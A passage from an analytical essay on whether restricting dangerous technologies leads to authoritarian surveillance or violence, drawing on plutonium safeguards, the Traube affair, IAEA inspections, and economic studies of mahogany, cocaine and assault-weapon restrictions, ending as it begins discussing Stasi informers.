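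Some tools for limiting what surveillance reveals already exist. Cryptographers have developed a method that lets police compare encrypted lists of the phones used near several crime scenes and learn only the numbers that appear on all of them. Before that, police had to see every number on every list. Airport scanners similarly let officers open only the bags that look suspicious.

The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks. As Nielsen says, Apple does not have the power of life and death over him. Apple's customers can also buy another phone, and a court can rule against the company. A body able to stop every mass murderer in the world would need powers of arrest everywhere, and nobody could switch to a rival. Nielsen himself describes surveillance as more of a natural monopoly than computing, which makes it harder to see how competition could restrain it.

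Oversight and divided control look more promising, but they take time. Several independent bodies can examine the evidence before police intervene if an attacker needs weeks to prepare, but if the attacker needs only an afternoon, officers will have to act first and justify their actions afterward. Nielsen leaves the design to future work, so nobody yet knows how many safeguards such a system could keep and still be fast enough.

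## Guarding plutonium in the 1970s and the fear of a police state

Bostrom's easy nukes are imaginary because bomb material is hard to get. In the early 1970s, the American nuclear industry wanted to make one such material, plutonium, an ordinary commodity. Critics predicted that the country would lose its civil liberties if it had to guard it. This was an early and unusually detailed version of the control argument, and we can now check it against half a century of events.

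A reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. In the law review article *Policing Plutonium*, Russell Ayres (1975) explained that thieves had posed little threat until then because the plutonium in used fuel sits among waste so radioactive that anyone handling it needs massive lead containers. Reprocessing removes this protection by separating the plutonium chemically. Under the industry's plan, shippers would take the separated plutonium to factories that mixed it with uranium to make new fuel, then take that fuel to reactors around the country, and thieves could strike at every stage.

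Separated plutonium is deadly if inhaled but needs no heavy shielding, so a small group could carry it away in airtight containers. Ayres thought such a group could buy everything else it needed from hardware and chemical suppliers, and might build a bomb as powerful as a thousand tons of TNT. Some people doubted that plutonium from power reactors would work in a weapon. In a speech, Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dismissed this doubt as "an old notion, recently revived in certain quarters". *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection of expert opinion from the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, reproduces the speech.

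### What Ayres expected

Ayres began with the workers. In 1974 Congress allowed the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to plutonium. The Kerr-McGee fuel plant in Oklahoma was already using lie detector tests to find out whether its workers belonged to the union and whether they had talked to reporters, joined anti-nuclear activities or had an affair with a colleague. The company moved workers who refused the test to menial jobs. An affair has no clear connection to theft, but Ayres expected courts to defer to the regulators, because a mistake in a worker's favour could be catastrophic.

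People outside the industry would come under suspicion too. A report to the Commission advised preparing for an armed attack by fifteen highly trained people, up to three of them insiders, and recommended infiltrating groups that might attempt one. The Supreme Court placed almost no limits on informers. Wiretaps normally needed a warrant, but judges refused only five of the 1,676 applications they received in 1971 and 1972.

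The harshest measures would follow a theft. Geiger counters are of little use for finding well-wrapped plutonium inside a building, so searchers would have to go in. The Supreme Court had already let housing inspectors obtain warrants covering whole areas, and Ayres thought the same reasoning would permit the search of an entire neighbourhood. If the thieves threatened to set off a bomb, the army might impose curfews and try civilians. If the thieves set a deadline only a few hours away, Ayres expected brutal interrogations and searches based on no information, which would "approach the establishment of tyranny".

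Ayres also foresaw disorder. The government could not enforce a curfew without telling people about the bomb, and residents might conclude that soldiers were trapping them beside it. He thought many would resist, so repression and disorder would occur together, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

Ayres makes a good case that the law would have done little to restrain officials, since he could cite existing court decisions. He is less persuasive about how officials would use that freedom. His most alarming predictions also depended on someone stealing plutonium, whereas the industry would involve vetting and informers even without a theft.

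Ayres wanted to keep plutonium out of commerce, or at least to make the Commission first assess the harm to civil liberties and consider safer methods, such as "spiking" plutonium with highly radioactive material to deter thieves. He wanted the decision made early because, once plutonium was in circulation, almost any police power would seem reasonable compared with the loss of a city. He therefore used the control argument *in favour of* a restriction, because strict rules about plutonium could spare the public much stricter rules about their own conduct.

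### The atomic state

Other lawyers shared the worry. Barton (1981), who had completed a study of nuclear safeguards and civil liberties in October 1975, returned to the subject for a New York University law symposium on nuclear power. The symposium's introduction, *The Setting* (1981), predicted that in a nuclear emergency the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and forced self-incrimination "would probably evaporate". Diamond (1981) noted that federal rules already called for barriers, surveillance and alarms at nuclear sites, and for deadly force when necessary. The activist newspaper Fifth Estate reported that the FBI and CIA might already be monitoring community groups concerned about nuclear power, but its evidence came from the preliminary results of a three-month-old inquiry.

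The best-known European version of this argument was Robert Jungk's *Der Atomstaat* (1977), published in English as *The New Tyranny*. Jungk argued that the dangers of accident, theft and sabotage would lead any country that committed itself to nuclear power into permanent surveillance, regardless of its constitution. He worried as much about the industry's employees as about protesters. He described workers at the French reprocessing plant at La Hague as fodder for radiation, and he expected the industry to select and mould people until they were as dependable as its machines. The book is a polemic, and it offers no way to separate the surveillance that plutonium causes from the surveillance that governments want anyway.

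The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ayres's argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner distinguished technologies that require a particular political arrangement, as he thought the atomic bomb plainly required a centralised, rigid chain of command, from those that are merely more compatible with one. He quoted Ayres's forecast that, with plutonium recycling, pressure to remove the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive would grow as the stockpile did. Winner conceded that nothing is required in an absolute sense, but argued that once the plants are running, people readily find reasons to adapt society to them.

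His distinction makes the prediction easier to test. If recycling plutonium *requires* authoritarian rule, a single democracy that recycles it for decades would refute the claim. If recycling only encourages authoritarian rule, the evidence would be smaller abuses that would not have happened without the plutonium.

### The bugging of Klaus Traube

The best example of such an abuse came to light in West Germany in 1977. Klaus Traube was in charge of developing fast-breeder reactors at the company Interatom. These reactors can produce more plutonium than they consume. His divorce lawyer, Inge Hornischer, also represented left-wing radicals, and the domestic intelligence service was tapping her telephone. Time reported that year that agents discovered the "Klaus" who regularly chatted with her was a leading nuclear expert. They then learned that he had spent ten days on holiday in Yugoslavia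 with Hans-Joachim Klein, a young radical. Four months after that holiday, Klein helped kidnap oil ministers at the OPEC meeting in Vienna.

The service warned Interatom, but did not want Traube dismissed at once in case he went underground and threatened nuclear revenge. Nine days after the Vienna raid, an agent questioned him about Klein at a Swiss ski resort. Meanwhile, other agents broke into his house near Cologne, photographed his papers and planted a microphone. They found no evidence against him, and broke in again two months later to remove the microphone. Interatom dismissed him anyway in February 1976. Traube demanded a federal investigation and received a letter clearing him of wrongdoing, but never got his job back.

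The public learned of this only because someone leaked the service's file to the magazine Der Spiegel. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, who had authorised the microphone, cited a constitutional clause on preventing imminent danger and noted that terrorists had tried to get into French nuclear facilities three times in 1975. Jungk told the press that the country was already on its way "to a nuclear state".

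The German Tribune (1977), which translated articles from the German press, carried a commentary that rejected each of Maihofer's possible legal defences. The constitution allowed the state to enter a home to avert a danger, but the agents had gone in to find out whether a danger existed. If the public good overrode Traube's rights, a minister would surely have consulted the chancellor, and Maihofer had not done so until Der Spiegel was about to publish. An emergency could not justify the break-in either, because the ministry could have taken the milder step of having Traube removed from his post. Maihofer had said that the evidence was too weak for a search warrant, and the commentary argued that it was therefore certainly too weak to justify an illegal search.

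That milder remedy matters for the control argument because taking away Traube's access protected the reactors as far as anything could, and the microphone in his home added nothing. The dismissal was also unjust, since he was innocent, but it kept him out of a workplace and did not require anyone to listen to his private conversations.

Politicians reacted slowly. That March, the West German parliament took up a question about a criminal investigation into the publication of the secret material, so the authorities were also pursuing the leak (Deutscher Bundestag, 1977). Jungle World, a German weekly, writes that Maihofer resigned after Der Spiegel published its evidence. This is true but misleading, because he stayed in office for more than a year and left in June 1978, eight days after Höcherl (1978) delivered a report on police failures in the hunt for the kidnappers of the industrialist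 Hanns Martin Schleyer. In April 1978 the three main parliamentary groups had introduced a motion to set up an eight-member commission to oversee the intelligence services (*Parlamentarische Kontrollkommission*, 1978). The Traube affair may have contributed to this, but the timing alone does not prove it.

Ayres had described almost this sequence, in which officials suspect someone because of the company he keeps, act without a judge and end his career without proof. But plutonium was not the only cause. West Germany was also campaigning against the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, and the authorities treated people with no connection to nuclear power similarly. Bahn, in a thesis on the group, describes how "sympathiser" became a label that could make anybody a suspect. In August 1977 the police held Eleonore Poensgen for six days over a banker's murder, although 22 guests at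 a birthday party could confirm when she had arrived. Terrorism would probably have led to illegal surveillance in West Germany even without reactors, but Traube's job made him a more frightening suspect.

The affair also did not lead to the authoritarian rule that Jungk feared. The press exposed the operation, the state cleared Traube, and he became one of the country's most prominent critics of nuclear power.

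### The plutonium economy that mostly failed to arrive

The United States gave up the plan that Ayres opposed, though mainly to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and American officials began to fear that selling reprocessing technology would help other countries do the same. President Gerald Ford announced in 1976 that the country should no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable, and Jimmy Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but companies did not resume reprocessing because it was expensive and fresh uranium was cheap. Nuclear power itself grew far less than planners had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission had forecast roughly a thousand large American reactors by 2000, but about a hundred were running that year.

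Britain, France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union went ahead with reprocessing fuel from power reactors. The Soviet Union provides little evidence on whether guarding plutonium leads to authoritarian control, because it was already a dictatorship. France is the best test. It gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, separates about ten tonnes of plutonium a year at La Hague, and sends it about 1,000 kilometres by road to a factory near Avignon that makes new fuel. Ayres worried about shipments of this kind. The French state protects them with armed escorts and considerable secrecy, yet voters have repeatedly removed governments from office and the courts have remained open.

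Britain armed its nuclear police under a 1976 law and let them pursue thieves outside nuclear sites. It stopped reprocessing in 2022, with about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium in storage. West Germany began building a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, where the state used more force against opponents of the plutonium than against anyone who wanted to steal it. In 1986, police there fought large crowds of protesters and dropped tear gas from helicopters. The electricity companies abandoned the plant in 1989, after finding it cheaper to send their fuel abroad.

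### How inspectors watch nuclear material

Each government is responsible for guarding the plutonium in its country from thieves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is responsible for detecting governments that divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards.

1. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it.
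2. Plant operators measure what enters, what leaves and what remains, and the government reports the figures.
3. Inspectors compare the records with the material itself by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.
4. They put seals on containers and cameras in places such as fuel storage ponds, to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.
5. They return on a schedule that depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. The agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, and of plutonium still inside used fuel within about three.
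6. If the figures do not add up and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Plants check for missing plutonium by calculating the material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. The result should be zero but never is, because nobody can measure plutonium perfectly as it moves through pipes and tanks. In Ayres's day, American rules tolerated an error of 0.5%. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which is planned to produce about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, that would be 40 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so five bombs' worth could disappear within the margin of error. Ayres argued that because of such errors, accounting would never be enough and somebody would have to watch the workers. Seals, cameras and resident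 inspectors reduce the problem but don't remove it.

People outside the plants, though, barely notice this kind of control. Inspectors need to know whether seals are intact, not what people nearby think about politics. A few hundred inspectors can cover well over a thousand sites because bomb material comes only from large, expensive plants. People who want to track AI chips hope that, as with uranium, few enough organizations handle them for a similar system to work.

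Inspectors who check only declared facilities can miss undeclared ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking its declared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which governments disclose more, including uranium mines and some research and manufacturing, and inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Broader coverage therefore required more intrusion, but this still affected mainly governments, companies and laboratories.

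### Was the fear exaggerated?

On one reading of this history, Ayres and Jungk were wrong. Several democracies separated tonnes of plutonium for decades, and none became a police state because of it. Vetting did take place, but it mostly affected people who had chosen to work in the industry. Courts and newspapers were also stronger checks on government than the critics expected, as Maihofer's case shows.

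The other reading is that the warnings were sound and the danger passed because the plutonium economy mostly never developed. A thousand American reactors running on recycled fuel would have meant many more shipments, many more workers to vet, and more chances of a theft that could lead to the citywide searches and martial law Ayres described. As far as is known, nobody has stolen enough separated plutonium for a bomb, so those predictions remain untested.

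The French record counts heavily against the claim that routine protection of plutonium leads to authoritarian rule, because France built much of what the critics feared. It is little evidence of how a democracy would behave with a stolen bomb in its capital. Ayres may well have been right about that case, and keeping plutonium out of American commerce was a way to avoid finding out that cost little, because plutonium was barely worth recycling. A technology that promised large profits would be much harder to give up.

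On either reading, the international restriction on bomb material is strong evidence against the broad version of the control argument. It has lasted more than fifty years in countries that still hold free elections, which is why Yudkowsky cites it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards are not the only reason the number is so low, since American allies such as West Germany and Japan also had less need of a bomb while the United States promised to defend them.

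### Unequal rights and the use of force

The burdens of this regime fall mainly on states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five still have their arsenals, and no court can make them keep that promise.

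Enforcement has been selective too. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons without breaking it. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed, at American urging, to trade with India anyway, which gave it much of what other countries had renounced the bomb to get. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. According to the breakdown argument, this kind of unfairness should destroy consent. So far it has caused a great deal of resentment, but North Korea is the only member to have announced that it was leaving.

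The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise anyone to attack a country that breaks it, but governments have used force in the name of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, although Iraq was a treaty member and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq then put far more effort into a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had weapons of mass destruction, although inspectors had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion destroyed the Iraqi state's monopoly on violence, and the civil war that followed killed far more people than any nuclear theft has.

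In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Iran's parliament responded by voting to suspend cooperation with the agency, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the country's highly enriched uranium was.

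## Bans on mahogany, cocaine and assault weapons, and their effect on killings

Bans on goods that many people want are a harder test of partial control than restrictions on plutonium, which hardly anybody wants to buy, because much of the trade continues on the black market. In a few cases, a government banned such a good, enforced a ban more strictly or let one lapse, and the change affected some places more than others. Economists have used these natural experiments to estimate how many people died as a result.

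### Why illegal trades turn violent

A timber merchant whose supplier takes the money and delivers nothing can go to court, but if selling that timber is a crime, the merchant can only accept the loss or threaten the supplier. A reputation for violence therefore helps a trader make others keep their promises and stay off the trader's territory. Chimeli and Soares (2017), in *The Use of Violence in Illegal Markets*, add that violence also occurs inside illegal businesses, over pay or over who succeeds the boss. These businesses tend to stay small because they cannot borrow openly and large ones attract attention, so there are many of them to fight one another.

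Enforcement can increase the revenue from an illegal good, which gives people more reason to rob its sellers. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2020) starts from the fact that people who badly want a good buy only a little less of it when the price rises. Suppose the police seize enough to cut sales by 10%, and the price rises by 20%. Sellers then take in 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much as before, and anyone who still has stock is worth robbing. The title refers to Hobbes's sovereign, who is not there to protect the stock.

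Banning a trade does not always make it violent. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, notes that Morocco and Turkey are major centres of the drug trade but have very low murder rates. Whether traders fight must therefore depend on something besides illegality.

### Brazil's mahogany ban

Brazil's mahogany ban gave economists a rare chance to study what happens when a government outlaws a legal trade. Brazil was the largest exporter of big-leaf mahogany, an Amazonian hardwood used for expensive furniture in the United States and Europe. From the mid-1990s, loggers needed a licence and an approved forest management plan. In March 1999 the government suspended 85% of those plans, and in October 2001 it banned all cutting, transport and sale of mahogany.

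Exporters kept shipping mahogany out of Brazil under another name. Brazilian export forms have one code for mahogany and another for "other tropical timber species", and exports under the second code jumped by 3,500% in September 1999. Officials inspected exports much less often than imports, and only an expert can tell mahogany from several similar woods.

Chimeli and Soares compared municipalities where mahogany grows naturally with those where it does not, before and after the restrictions. They focused on the state of Pará, which had supplied more than 70% of the exports. From 1995 to 1998 the two groups had similar murder rates, at 14.7 a year per 100,000 people in the mahogany areas and 13.1 elsewhere. From 1999 to 2013 the averages were 44.1 and 25.3. Killings rose in both groups, as they did in much of rural Brazil, but they rose by about 17 more per 100,000 in the mahogany areas.

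After adjusting for differences such as income and farming, Chimeli and Soares estimate 11 extra killings per 100,000 people in the first three years and about 19 per 100,000 between 2002 and 2008. That amounts to roughly 5,170 deaths in Pará over fifteen years, or one for every $180,000 to $270,000 of illegal trade.

Most of the increase was among men aged 15 to 39, and most of those men died away from home, which is consistent with violence in the illegal mahogany trade. Recorded deaths from land conflicts did not rise, which counts against land disputes as the cause. The mahogany areas also did not become poorer than the rest of the state. Some of the victims had obstructed the loggers. Adilson Prestes, a landless worker in the town of Novo Progresso, was shot and killed in July 2004, allegedly for telling the authorities about illegal mahogany cutting and a secret cemetery.

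The study has some weaknesses. Pará accounts for nearly all the effect, and in the other mahogany states the increase was small and mostly not statistically significant. The death records do not show who killed whom or why. Loggers may also have been rushing to cut what they could before the government seriously enforced the ban, in which case the killings might have declined on their own. The effect is also surprisingly large for a trade worth about 1% of Pará's economy, which would have to explain the whole difference between the two groups. Some of those deaths may have resulted from other crimes that involved the same roads and gunmen.

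Later events support this explanation. For years the government had fined illegal loggers but collected only 0.6% of the fines. From the end of 2007 it targeted the municipalities with the most deforestation, checking land titles there for fraud and restricting rural businesses' access to subsidised credit. Exports of "other" timber began to fall in early 2008. The gap in killings narrowed a year or two later, and from 2010 it was no longer statistically significant. Soares told the American Economic Association that anyone considering a ban should first ask whether the government has the means to enforce it.

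A complete ban can make enforcement harder. Licensed loggers have a reason to report poachers who undercut them, but few licensed loggers remained once the government had suspended most licences. Chimeli and Soares suggest this is one reason total exports, counting both codes, seem to have risen for a time after the restrictions. No gap in killings appeared during the years of licensing, but this is weak evidence for licences in general because these ones were not very restrictive. The 1998 export quota was higher than Brazil's recent exports.

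### Colombian seizures and Mexican killings

Cocaine was illegal throughout the period that Castillo and colleagues studied, so their work measures the effect of stricter enforcement, not of a ban. In 2006 Colombia began shifting effort from eradicating coca crops to seizing shipments and destroying laboratories. Seizures rose from 127 tonnes that year to 203 in 2009, and the supply of Colombian cocaine remaining after seizures fell from about 520 tonnes to 200. Mexico is the main route for this cocaine into the United States, and its murder rate almost tripled between 2005 and 2010.

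Those trends prove little by themselves, because Mexican president Felipe Calderón began his own campaign against the drug cartels in December 2006. Castillo and colleagues therefore looked at monthly fluctuations. If Colombian police seize an unusually large amount of cocaine one month, that should affect Mexican gangs only by leaving them less to sell.

One study found that a 1% increase in a month's cocaine seizures raised the murder rate by 0.06% to 0.09% across Mexico, and by 0.12% to 0.16% in the fifth of municipalities closest to the American border. Among places with cartels, killings rose only where at least two operated, which is consistent with cartels fighting each other over the money.

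On these estimates, and with some further assumptions, the shortage explains 10% to 14% of the rise in Mexico's murder rate between 2006 and 2009. Unemployment may explain some of the rest. Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2019) argue in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* that when men lose legitimate jobs, trafficking becomes more profitable and criminal organisations fight to control it.

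The month-to-month method could mislead if police seize more in months when traffickers ship more, because a large seizure would then indicate plentiful supply. The yearly figures also fit the theory poorly. The Colombian supply fell by about 62%, while the American street price rose from about $135 to $185 per pure gram, or 37%. If all of that cocaine had gone to American users, their spending on it would have fallen to a little over half its earlier level, but the theory holds only if their spending rose. This does not refute the theory, because some of the cocaine went to other countries and Peru and Bolivia also produce it, but it means that most of the support for the theory has to come from the monthly results.

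Whatever the exact number of deaths, Colombia's cocaine seizures led to killings in Mexico, so a government that judges a restriction by violence at home can miss most of the harm.

### Crackdowns by Mexican mayors

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied enforcement inside Mexico. Mayors from Calderón's party, the National Action Party (PAN), were more likely than others to ask for federal forces and could appoint police chiefs willing to share information with those forces. Towns that elect PAN mayors differ from other towns in many ways, so Dell used 152 municipalities where a PAN candidate had won or lost by five percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008. Luck decides much of the outcome in races that close. The two groups of towns had similar incomes, schooling and geography, and their murder rates had been similar for 17 years.

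After the new mayors took office, drug-related killings roughly doubled where the PAN had narrowly lost and rose to 5.5 times their earlier level where it had narrowly won. The difference was about 33 deaths a year per 100,000 people over the mayor's three-year term.

More than 85% of Mexico's drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing other traffickers. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the gang in control of a town and tempted its rivals to take over. The rivals had little to fear from the law, since fewer than 20% of Mexican murders led to an arrest. In the state of Chihuahua, the figure for 2010 was 3.6%. This is a particularly bad kind of partial control, because the state was strong enough to arrest gang leaders but too weak to punish the killings that followed.

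The crackdowns also moved the trade. Dell modelled the cheapest smuggling routes along Mexico's roads to predict where traffickers would go after a new PAN mayor made a town too risky. In places that gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized rose by 18%, and the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. *Landing on Water* (Pereira, Pucci and Soares, 2025) studies the same kind of displacement in the Brazilian Amazon, where the authorities were trying to stop drug flights.

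Dell could not see where the army and the federal police had gone, because the government does not release those records by municipality. The evidence that PAN mayors cracked down harder is therefore indirect. After narrow PAN wins, more people died in clashes between police and criminals, and arrests of senior traffickers were about twice as common. When the sample includes every PAN contest instead of just the close ones, the effect on drug-related killings is still positive but no longer statistically significant, though the effect on all murders still is.

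### Why enforcement calmed Pará and inflamed Mexico

Stricter enforcement seems to have reduced killings in Brazil but increased them in Mexico, so any lesson drawn from these cases has to fit both results.

Part of the explanation is how much buyers cut back when prices rise. Chimeli and Soares estimate that a 1% rise in the price of mahogany reduces purchases by about 2.2%, presumably because buyers can switch to other materials. Dell cites research that puts the figure for cocaine at about 0.5%. If the authorities take a tenth of the mahogany off the market, its price should rise by 4% or 5% and sellers' income should fall by about 6%. Taking away a tenth of the cocaine should raise its price by about 20% and sellers' income by about 8%. Enforcement therefore reduced the money to be fought over in the mahogany trade and increased it in the cocaine trade. The mahogany figure is rough because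 it counts all the "other" timber as mahogany.

It also matters whom the authorities target. Brazil put pressure on rural businesses, which had fixed addresses and could lose land and loans. Mexico removed gang leaders but left their routes for others to take. *The Logic of Violence in Drug War* (Castillo and Kronick, 2020) presents a theoretical model of this choice. In the model, killing leaders makes crime bosses short-sighted, so they prefer seizing territory to sharing profits, and the only way to reduce violence without increasing the drug supply is to target the most violent traffickers first. Dell similarly recommends putting murder investigations ahead of the fight against trafficking.

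The earlier conclusion that the breakdown argument is strongest where coverage is low fits Brazil, where killings peaked while the state was catching almost nobody and subsided once it caught more. It fits Mexico less well, because raising coverage part of the way increased the violence there. A government with a poorly enforced ban may have to go through a more violent period before it can enforce the ban well, and it may not succeed.

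The studies support the breakdown argument only in part. They show that people who can no longer settle disputes through the law may turn to violence. But in both countries most of the additional dead were probably in or near the illegal trade, and none of the researchers measured whether the general public had lost trust in the courts or the government. People outside the trade suffered too. Mexican gangs demand protection money from street traders and others whom the state does little to protect, and Dell found signs that crackdowns lowered earnings in unregistered businesses and kept some women out of work. This disorder comes from rich criminals and weak policing, and it would be a stretch to blame it on a public loss of faith in the law.

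### When the assault weapons ban lapsed

Evidence from firearms suggests the opposite. In 1994 the United States banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles and other "assault weapons", and the ban expired on schedule in September 2004. Sales then became legal in Texas, Arizona and New Mexico, which had no bans of their own, but remained illegal in California, which did. In *Cross-Border Spillover*, Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013) studied how this affected people on the Mexican side of the border.

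The ban's expiry made a good natural experiment because Congress had set the date a decade earlier and could not have been responding to Mexican crime. Mexico has very strict gun laws and a single legal gun shop, run by the defence ministry. Around 90% of the confiscated weapons it submitted for tracing came from the United States. Smugglers mostly drive guns across the border a few at a time, and the risk and cost grow with distance. A cartel near California could not easily get rifles from Texas, because it would have had to cross a rival's territory.

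The comparison covered 106 municipalities within 100 miles of the border from 2002 to 2006, ending before Calderón's campaign could distort the results. After the ban lapsed, murders rose by 60% more in places beside the crossings into Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in places 100 miles away. The increase began within about three months. Dube and colleagues estimated 238 additional deaths a year, about 21% of all murders in the area. Nearly all the extra killings involved guns. The Mexican army also began to seize more rifles near those crossings, but not significantly more handguns.

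Only three of the municipalities directly on the border lie opposite California, so a violent year in Tijuana could distort a simple comparison. The main estimate avoids relying on those three by using each municipality's distance from the nearest crossing outside California. The Sinaloa cartel's fight for smuggling routes near Texas in these years could also have affected the results. Dube and colleagues allowed for drug seizures and policing on both sides of the border, and got similar results when they left out the places closest to each of the other three border states in turn. This makes a local gang war a less likely explanation but doesn't quite rule it out.

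A more serious difficulty is that killings in Mexico did not detectably fall when the ban began in 1994. Guns last for decades, so cutting off new ones does little at first about those people already own. With any durable technology, the harm from lifting a restriction can arrive years sooner than the benefit of imposing one.

Dube and colleagues also point to politics. For most of the twentieth century a single party ran Mexico, and its mayors took bribes from one cartel and left it alone. As elections became competitive in the 1990s, no mayor could promise a cartel protection for long, and rivals moved in. The lapse of the ban did much more damage in places with closer political competition. The estimate would be 118 extra deaths a year if the whole area had had average competition, and 444 if competition had been one standard deviation above average everywhere. The corrupt deals had restrained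 violence, much like the privileges that North and colleagues think keep the peace in most societies. Democracy removed that restraint before the police and courts could replace it.

### Goods that people want and weapons that people use

Banning mahogany could save trees, but because mahogany is not a weapon, the ban was likely to affect violence only by starting fights over the trade. Restricting a weapon can also start fights over the trade, but it can make existing fights less deadly.

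Alcohol falls between the two. Chimeli and Soares describe research by Owens on American prohibition in the 1920s, which suggests that killings shifted towards people in their twenties, as one would expect if bootleggers were shooting each other. Fewer people of other ages were killed, partly because people drank less, and the overall age-adjusted murder rate stayed about the same.

The rifles in the border study were illegal in Mexico before and after 2004, and cartels were already smuggling them. The lapse of the American ban made them cheaper and easier to get in that illegal market. The study therefore shows the effect of more weapons, but it can't rule out that a new ban would create a violent black market. It does show that a restriction can be worth having even if some weapons get past it. Killings rose when the American ban ended, even though rifles could have reached Mexico from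 Central America all along.

Restricting a technology capable of mass killing could prevent far more deaths than it causes. The mahogany trade led to about 345 deaths a year in Pará. A ban with the same toll would still save lives on average if it reduced the yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people by more than about 1 in 2,900. Researchers can count deaths like those in Pará, but nobody can measure such a reduction in risk.

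### What would carry over to a dangerous technology

The risk that banning a technology will lead to violence depends first on how many people would buy it illegally and what else they could buy instead. Gangs do not fight over a product with a handful of customers, which is one reason a ban on weaponised pathogens is unlikely to cause violence like that of the Mexican drug war. Substitutes also reduce the risk. Chimeli and Soares suggest that the world phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because industry had cheap alternatives. The risk is greater if a ban takes equipment with many ordinary uses, such as laboratory machines or powerful computers, away from thousands of buyers who have no comparable substitute.

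Profit attracts violence, but the number of killings per dollar varies between trades. Mexican traffickers earn about $25 billion a year from wholesale sales in the United States, and in 2010 Mexico had 15,258 drug-related killings, or one for about every $1.6 million. The mahogany trade had six to nine times as many killings per dollar. The expected size of a black market in a new technology is therefore not enough to predict how many deaths it would cause.

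Whether a government can tighten a leaky ban depends on how easily the product can be hidden and how long its supply chain is. Cocaine is compact, and when the police close one road, traffickers use another. Mahogany comes in large logs from a known part of the forest and leaves through ports, so Brazil was eventually able to control the trade, even though the wood was easy to mislabel. A technology that depends on a few factories should be easier still to control, because officials can watch the factories instead of chasing dealers. But if they catch only part of the output and buyers are desperate for the rest, they may enrich whoever still has some to sell, as Colombia did.

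The risk of killings also depends on whether people in the trade can still go to court. A licensing system leaves most of them with enforceable contracts, a right of appeal and a business they would lose if they hired gunmen. Even an illegal deal is less likely to end in a shooting if those involved have legal businesses to protect, as a company reselling smuggled AI chips might. A total ban removes these protections and incentives for anyone who stays in the trade, so it is safest where hardly anyone would want to stay.

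## Surveillance in East Germany and China

The breakdown argument holds only if surveillance weakens trust and the loss of trust causes violence. The studies of mahogany, cocaine and rifles measured killings but not trust. East Germany offers better evidence on trust, because its secret police recruited far more informers in some counties than in others, and researchers could question the residents after the regime fell. China offers better evidence on disorder, because some local police forces bought more facial recognition technology than others.

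### The Stasi's informers

The German Democratic Republic, the communist state that ruled eastern Germany from 1949 to 1990, founded its Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in 1950. A wave of strikes and demonstrations in June 1953 surprised the government, and the Stasi grew substantially afterwards. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in a country of roughly 17 million people.

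Informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly told a Stasi officer about their friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away. Officers rarely forced anyone to inform. Some people agreed because they believed in socialism and others because it helped their careers.

The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests. It spread stories about its critics that contained just enough truth to sound plausible. It kept people it suspected out of university, blocked their promotions or had them fired, and their relatives often got into trouble too. People lost recourse as well as privacy, because someone who missed a promotion could not easily find out why, let alone appeal.

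### Comparing neighbours across a district border

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, so comparing heavily and lightly watched places could be misleading. To address this, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border (*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, working paper 2019, journal article 2021).

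The method relies on differences in surveillance between East German districts. The government in Berlin made the country's laws and policies, and the districts carried them out, but the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory. Magdeburg district had 8% of the population but 17% of the telephone conversations that the Stasi tapped. Neighbouring counties under different Stasi offices could therefore have the same laws and similar industries but different numbers of informers.

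The comparison had four steps.

1. Lichter and colleagues calculated each county's informer density, the share of its residents who were actively spying for the Stasi, averaged over 1980 to 1988. The mean was 0.38%, and counties ranged from 0.12% to 1.03%.
2. They paired each county on a district border with a neighbour on the other side.
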